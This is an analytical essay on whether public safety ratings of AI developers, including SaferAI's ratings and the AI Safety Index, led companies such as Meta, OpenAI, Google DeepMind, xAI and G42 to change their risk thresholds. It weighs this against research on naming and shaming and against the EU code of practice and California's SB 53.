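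xAI made matters worse for itself by attaching its number to the wrong consequence. As a condition of release, the MASK limit left only two options when a model failed, to withhold the model or to break the policy. Had the framework said that a dishonesty rate above 50% would lead to a further test in the setting where people would use the model, xAI could have run that test on Grok Code Fast 1, published the result and kept its word. Graders could encourage this by giving credit when a company reports that a model has crossed a threshold and then does what it said it would do.

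## Whether the grades caused developers to change

Anthropic's and xAI's thresholds both ended up with fewer numbers than they started with, so grading was evidently not enough to prevent that. But grades could still have slowed the decline or improved thresholds at other companies.

### Why raters expect companies to respond

Stelling and colleagues describe several ways a public rating might help. A poor rating can hurt a company's reputation, which matters if it wants to hire researchers or stay on good terms with regulators. A high mark for one company makes it harder for a rival to claim that the practice is premature or impractical. A company can also use a detailed rating to see what to fix, so SaferAI attached a suggested improvement to each of its 780 marks.

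The argument builds on *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which proposed seven criteria but did not grade anyone. Alaga et al. hoped for a "race to the top", with companies competing to be seen as the best in their class. They thought this more likely if the grades were public and seen as legitimate. They also conceded that criteria as general as theirs, such as "credibility", might not give companies advice they could act on.

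At least one developer disputes the legitimacy of the AI Safety Index. Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, because businesses that use Mistral's models can build in whatever safety controls they need. A company that rejects the standard has little reason to be embarrassed by a low mark. (The objection does not explain why Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.)

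### The research on public ratings

Stelling and colleagues write that, according to research, companies often respond to public evaluation, but the four works they cite support this claim poorly. Judging by its title, one is about sexual activity and contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren, and was presumably cited by mistake.

Two others are about recruitment. Turban and Greening's *Corporate social performance and organizational attractiveness to prospective employees* (1997) found that independent ratings of companies' social performance were related to their reputations and their appeal as employers. That gives a company a motive to care about its rating, but it does not show that any company changed its behavior to get a better one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Corporate Social Responsibility to Win the War for Talent* describes companies such as Home Depot and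 SAP pledging employee volunteers to improve their image with potential recruits. Volunteering is easy to publicize, but it is different from correcting a fault that a rater has found.

Van Erp's *Shaming and Compliance* reviews studies of naming and shaming, in which governments publish the names of tax debtors, polluters and unsafe employers. Most found that publicity improved compliance, but only among people and companies that cared about their reputations and accepted the rule as legitimate.

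Slovenia's experience with naming tax debtors bears on AI scorecards. The government announced that it would publish the names of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than €5,000 in tax. Tax debt fell by 8.5% before the first list came out, but 96% of the businesses on that list were also on the second, so the threat of being named had worked much better than being named. If AI companies behave in the same way, grades might have their effect shortly before they are published, and a company that has already received several bad grades may have little reason to fear another.

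Attention to published information also fades. Toxic emissions from factories in the United States had halved ten years after the country began publishing figures on them, but the effect of publication levelled off as the volume of information grew and press interest fell.

Pressure from employees can influence a company more than pressure from customers. When American safety inspectors issued a press release about a dangerous workplace, nearby companies in the same industry improved their compliance. The effect was two to three times that of an inspection, but it appeared only where unions were strong. This was probably because workers read the press releases and put pressure on their employers. Skilled AI researchers could apply similar pressure even without a union because they are hard to replace, so a bad grade might influence a developer if its staff took it seriously.

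Investors are less likely to respond to the grades. Van Erp cites studies in which share prices fell after accounting fraud, which harms shareholders, but not after environmental offences or human rights violations, which harm outsiders. Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would also be outsiders.

### Cheap improvements and unwelcome praise

Research on environmental ratings is closer to the case of AI safety scorecards, since an independent agency issued the grades. In *Shamed and Able*, Chatterji and Toffel (2007) studied more than 650 American firms, using the agency's decision to rate a wider range of companies. The firms that improved most had poor ratings and low-cost ways to improve. According to Chicago Booth Review's (2015) summary of their work, poorly rated firms tend to reduce toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none.

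This supports the raters' theory, but companies make the changes that are easy. A developer can set up a risk committee in a few weeks, but setting a rule-out score for biological weapons may require research that nobody has done and could delay the release of a profitable model.

A good rating can lead companies to do less of what earned it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe a rating agency that classed large American companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. The agency hoped the other companies would give more, but they did not respond, and the companies rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers did not want shareholders to think they were giving away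 too much, or to attract the scrutiny that comes with a good reputation.

Anthropic was at the top of the AI Safety Index when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. That fits the pattern, but Anthropic's reasons were that the tests were ambiguous and that competitors would carry on if it paused, and both would have applied whatever its grade.

### What would count as evidence of an effect

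The most direct evidence that a rating caused a change would be the developer saying so. Without that, a close match between the change and a rater's recommendation would be evidence if the developer was unlikely to have got the idea elsewhere. Timing can also help, if the change came after the rating and before any law or earlier promise required it.

When a company's change matches one of SaferAI's suggestions, the rating may not have caused it. SaferAI gave every company 65 suggestions, so almost any improvement to a framework will match one of them. The suggestions also overlap with the law. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), SaferAI scored developers against texts that included the code. A company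 that rewrote its framework for EU regulators would probably score higher with SaferAI even if nobody at the company had read the ratings.

It also helps to look at companies that escaped grading. If they changed just as much, the grades were probably not the reason.

### Frameworks appeared where companies had promised them

The number of companies with safety frameworks can be roughly compared before and after the scorecards began. In September 2024, before SaferAI's first ratings or the first index, Alaga and colleagues counted four companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) and another 13 that had promised to have one by February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with frameworks.

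All twelve had promised a framework in Seoul or joined the pledge later. They include Amazon, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere, which neither AI Lab Watch nor the index graded. DeepSeek received very poor grades from both and still has no framework, and Alibaba has none after two editions of the index. Neither company had promised one. Z.ai and Mistral did promise frameworks but still have none, despite bad grades.

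A company's promise to governments predicted whether it would publish a framework, but its grade did not. The promise may not have caused publication, because companies that already intended to write a framework would have been more willing to sign. Even so, the grades can account for little of the difference between companies that published and those that did not.

### G42, which had the raters' help

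G42, the company in the United Arab Emirates that came third in SaferAI's ratings, is the clearest case of influence. G42 says on its website that it worked with SaferAI and METR to build its framework. In a press release, it credits the two organisations with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies" in the framework.

G42 openly acknowledged the influence of SaferAI, one of the raters. But that influence came through advice, and fear of a bad grade may have played no part. G42 had also already promised to publish a framework, so the advice explains what the framework contains but not why G42 published one.

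The contents are a good test of the idea that companies need specific advice, because few kinds of advice could be more specific than help from the people who write the criteria. The table compares G42's marks in April 2026 with the median of all twelve companies.

| Part of SaferAI's rating | G42 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% |
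| Risk identification | 17% | 16% |
| KRI thresholds in words | 25% | 25% |
| KRI thresholds in numbers | 10% | 10% |

G42 did much better than its peers on governance and about the same on everything else. It got the median mark on both criteria for capability thresholds. But it got 90% for describing in words how secure its models must be at each level, so the help it received may have improved one kind of threshold.

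SaferAI may not have settled its 65 criteria when it advised G42, and G42 may have rejected some of the advice. But if a company can work with a rater and still get an average score, not knowing what raters want is a poor explanation for missing capability thresholds. G42's results look more like those of the firms Chatterji and Toffel studied, which improved where it cost little to do so.

Other companies have also been slow to follow G42, whose management committee for AI risk shows that such a committee is feasible. Of the eleven others, Meta scored 25% on that criterion and the rest scored zero. However, only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, so most companies had not updated the document that would describe a new committee.

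### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Between December 2025 and the summer of 2026, Meta rose two places in the index, and the Future of Life Institute listed its more detailed safety framework as a sign of progress. Meta improved less than its change in rank suggests. In December, it ranked sixth, behind xAI and Z.ai (Fortune, 2025), with a score of 1.10. With the same score, it would still have come fourth in 2026, because xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88.

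Meta's score did rise, by 0.22. Going by the published letters, its grade for Risk Assessment went up by 0.3 and its grade for Safety Frameworks by 0.4. Together these account for

(0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 6 = 0.12,

or about half of the increase.

Meta's new framework, published in April 2026, includes a numerical threshold, which the raters had been asking for. SaferAI had given Meta's earlier framework 0% for numerical capability thresholds, and the new one uses a fixed score on simple challenges to rule out some cyber risks in models. Meta published it about two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, a time when a company worried about its next grade might act.

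Other causes could explain Meta's improvement equally well. By April 2026, Meta had to comply with new laws that covered thresholds. The Future of Life Institute had already said in its December 2025 report that Meta's "new safety framework may support more robust future disclosures", so some of the improvement was probably under way before Meta received its December grade. Meta also left out scores for chemical and biological weapons, where a response to the raters would have been most valuable.

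Meta's earlier gain in SaferAI's ratings is even weaker evidence that the grades caused developers to change, because Meta published its first framework just before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the promises made in Seoul.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its framework on April 15, 2025, about six months after SaferAI's first ratings and four months after the first index. No legal requirement applied yet, so this is one of the few revisions whose timing could support the raters' theory that grades lead developers to change.

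The content of OpenAI's 2025 framework gives less reason to think the grades caused its changes. In the original framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete and included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new ones. The 2025 version dropped this, and SaferAI gave it 0% for identifying unknown risks. That change and the new clause about competitors' safeguards went against what SaferAI considers good practice. OpenAI also included a fairly precise threshold for AI research, which SaferAI later praised, but there is no sign that a rater suggested it.

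Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision came two months after grades from both SaferAI and the index. Besides making its capability thresholds vaguer, the company cut other details that outsiders could have checked. The previous version listed the evidence DeepMind would monitor after releasing a model, such as attempted misuse and the results of further testing, but the new one referred only to "post-market monitoring". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a clause that let it justify a release by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models.

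DeepMind extended its framework to more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and SaferAI has a criterion that rewards this. But the index panel raised DeepMind's grade for its framework that December, while SaferAI was marking the same document down. A company trying to please both raters would have had trouble working out what they wanted. Reputational pressure works best when critics agree on the fault, so this disagreement weakens the theory that grades cause developers to change, and neither rater can fix that alone.

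### The cheapest fix

Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests a more specific test. If grades work, companies should make the easiest improvements first. OpenAI and DeepMind both set some cut-off scores in advance, so publishing those scores would be an unusually easy improvement for them.

Both Stein-Perlman and the STREAM reviewers had asked DeepMind to publish its alert score for AI research, so DeepMind almost certainly knew of the request, but it had still not published the score in June 2026.

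OpenAI had changed its reporting slightly. It said that GPT-5.5 fell below predetermined thresholds on some biological tests, but not what those thresholds were. STREAM may have contributed to this change, but it may equally have been due to the model's greater ability, since OpenAI now had to explain why such a strong model was not in the top category.

Anthropic's case is similarly ambiguous. In December 2025 the institute listed the lack of a human uplift trial as one of the ways the company's practice had worsened. Anthropic then ran one for Claude Opus 4.6. This is what we would expect if the grades caused developers to change, but Anthropic had run such trials before anyone marked it down for not doing so, and it did not run one for Opus 4.7, the next model the index graded.

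### Who answers the survey

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, whereas at first they had shown little or no interest.

Participation has grown since the first edition but has recently stalled. Five of eight companies took part in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026, a fall from 63% to 56%. The 2026 participants were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI had taken part before but did not in 2026. A bad grade probably did not drive it away, since it had placed fourth in the previous edition.

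Answering is also cheap, and it counts toward the grade. It is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so if reviewers weighted them equally, going from an F to an A on it would add

4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = 0.07

to a company's overall score. A company that answers may "care", as Tegmark puts it, or may simply have noticed this.

The companies' answers to the institute's questions are still the best documented effect of the index. Companies disclosed information about whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of their models because the institute asked. But a company can describe its practices without changing them. The largest block of questions, sixteen of them, is about whistleblowing, while nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams.

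### What the law requires, and when

Developers now have legal reasons to write about thresholds. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and providers can show compliance by signing the code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, which include measurable thresholds with safety margins under Measure 4.1. Under California's SB 53, developers may state thresholds in words, but their frameworks must also cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of the law, which carries fines of up to $1 million.

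The timeline shows how little room there is to separate the grades from these duties and from the Seoul promise.

| Date | Grades | Promises and laws | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | SaferAI's first ratings | | Anthropic's version 2.0 |
| Dec 2024 | First index | | |
| Jan 2025 | | SB 53 introduced in California | |
| Feb 2025 | | Seoul promises fall due | Meta's first framework, xAI's draft |
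| Apr 2025 | | | OpenAI's revision |
| July 2025 | SaferAI's new ratings, second index | EU code published | |
| Aug–Sept 2025 | | | xAI's final framework, DeepMind's revision |
| Dec 2025 | Third index | | xAI's and Anthropic's documents for compliance |
| Feb 2026 | | | Anthropic's version 3 |
| Apr 2026 | | | Meta's revision |
| June 2026 | | | xAI's revision |
| July 2026 | Fourth index | | |

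The EU published its code on July 10, 2025, and MLex reported the new grades from SaferAI and the index on July 17. Timing alone cannot show whether changes made after that week were responses to raters or to regulators. Only the revisions between October 2024 and July 2025 came after some grades and before the code, and two of those were first frameworks or drafts due under the Seoul promise. OpenAI's revision is the main exception, but SB 53 was already before California's legislature at that point.

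The evidence that SB 53 influenced developers is clearer than the evidence that the ratings did. The documents that xAI and Anthropic wrote to comply with the law both use its figure of 50 deaths. No similarly specific detail connects a revised threshold to a recommendation from SaferAI, AI Lab Watch or the index.

Law explains the existence and length of these documents better than it explains their thresholds, though. The institute observed in 2026 that the five leading Western developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that parts of these frameworks still lacked quantitative thresholds. xAI deleted its last two numerical limits in June 2026, even though both the EU code and the raters favoured measurable ones.

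Grades might also influence developers through regulation. Alaga and colleagues argued that regulators may one day have to judge whether a framework is adequate, and that outsiders should start developing the skills to do so. A regulator could adopt SaferAI's criteria, or use its marks to decide which company to question first. The ratings would then affect thresholds even if low marks had never embarrassed executives.

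### What someone with inside access could find out

No scorecard can test Tegmark's claim about internal discussions. An outside reviewer with access to a company's staff and documents could ask who proposed a change to a threshold, read earlier drafts, and see whether anyone mentioned a rating. Alaga and colleagues suggested similar audits as one way to apply their rubric, with a third party seeing confidential information and talking to key personnel.

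Such a reviewer could also read DeepMind's unpublished alert scores and judge whether they are too high. For any company, an auditor could check whether it set a cut-off before or after seeing the result, whether testers seriously tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether managers overruled staff who thought a model had crossed the cut-off.

The company usually sets the terms of a review, so a reviewer who is given access may still not produce a useful answer. In the policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those limits, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had compared a score with its threshold but would not have to say whether the threshold made sense. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. OpenAI's framework provides for outside checks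 on security and safeguards, but not an audit of whether the company follows the framework as a whole.

Outside evaluators also have to be free to publish. SaferAI checked whether companies had committed to letting them write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored zero.
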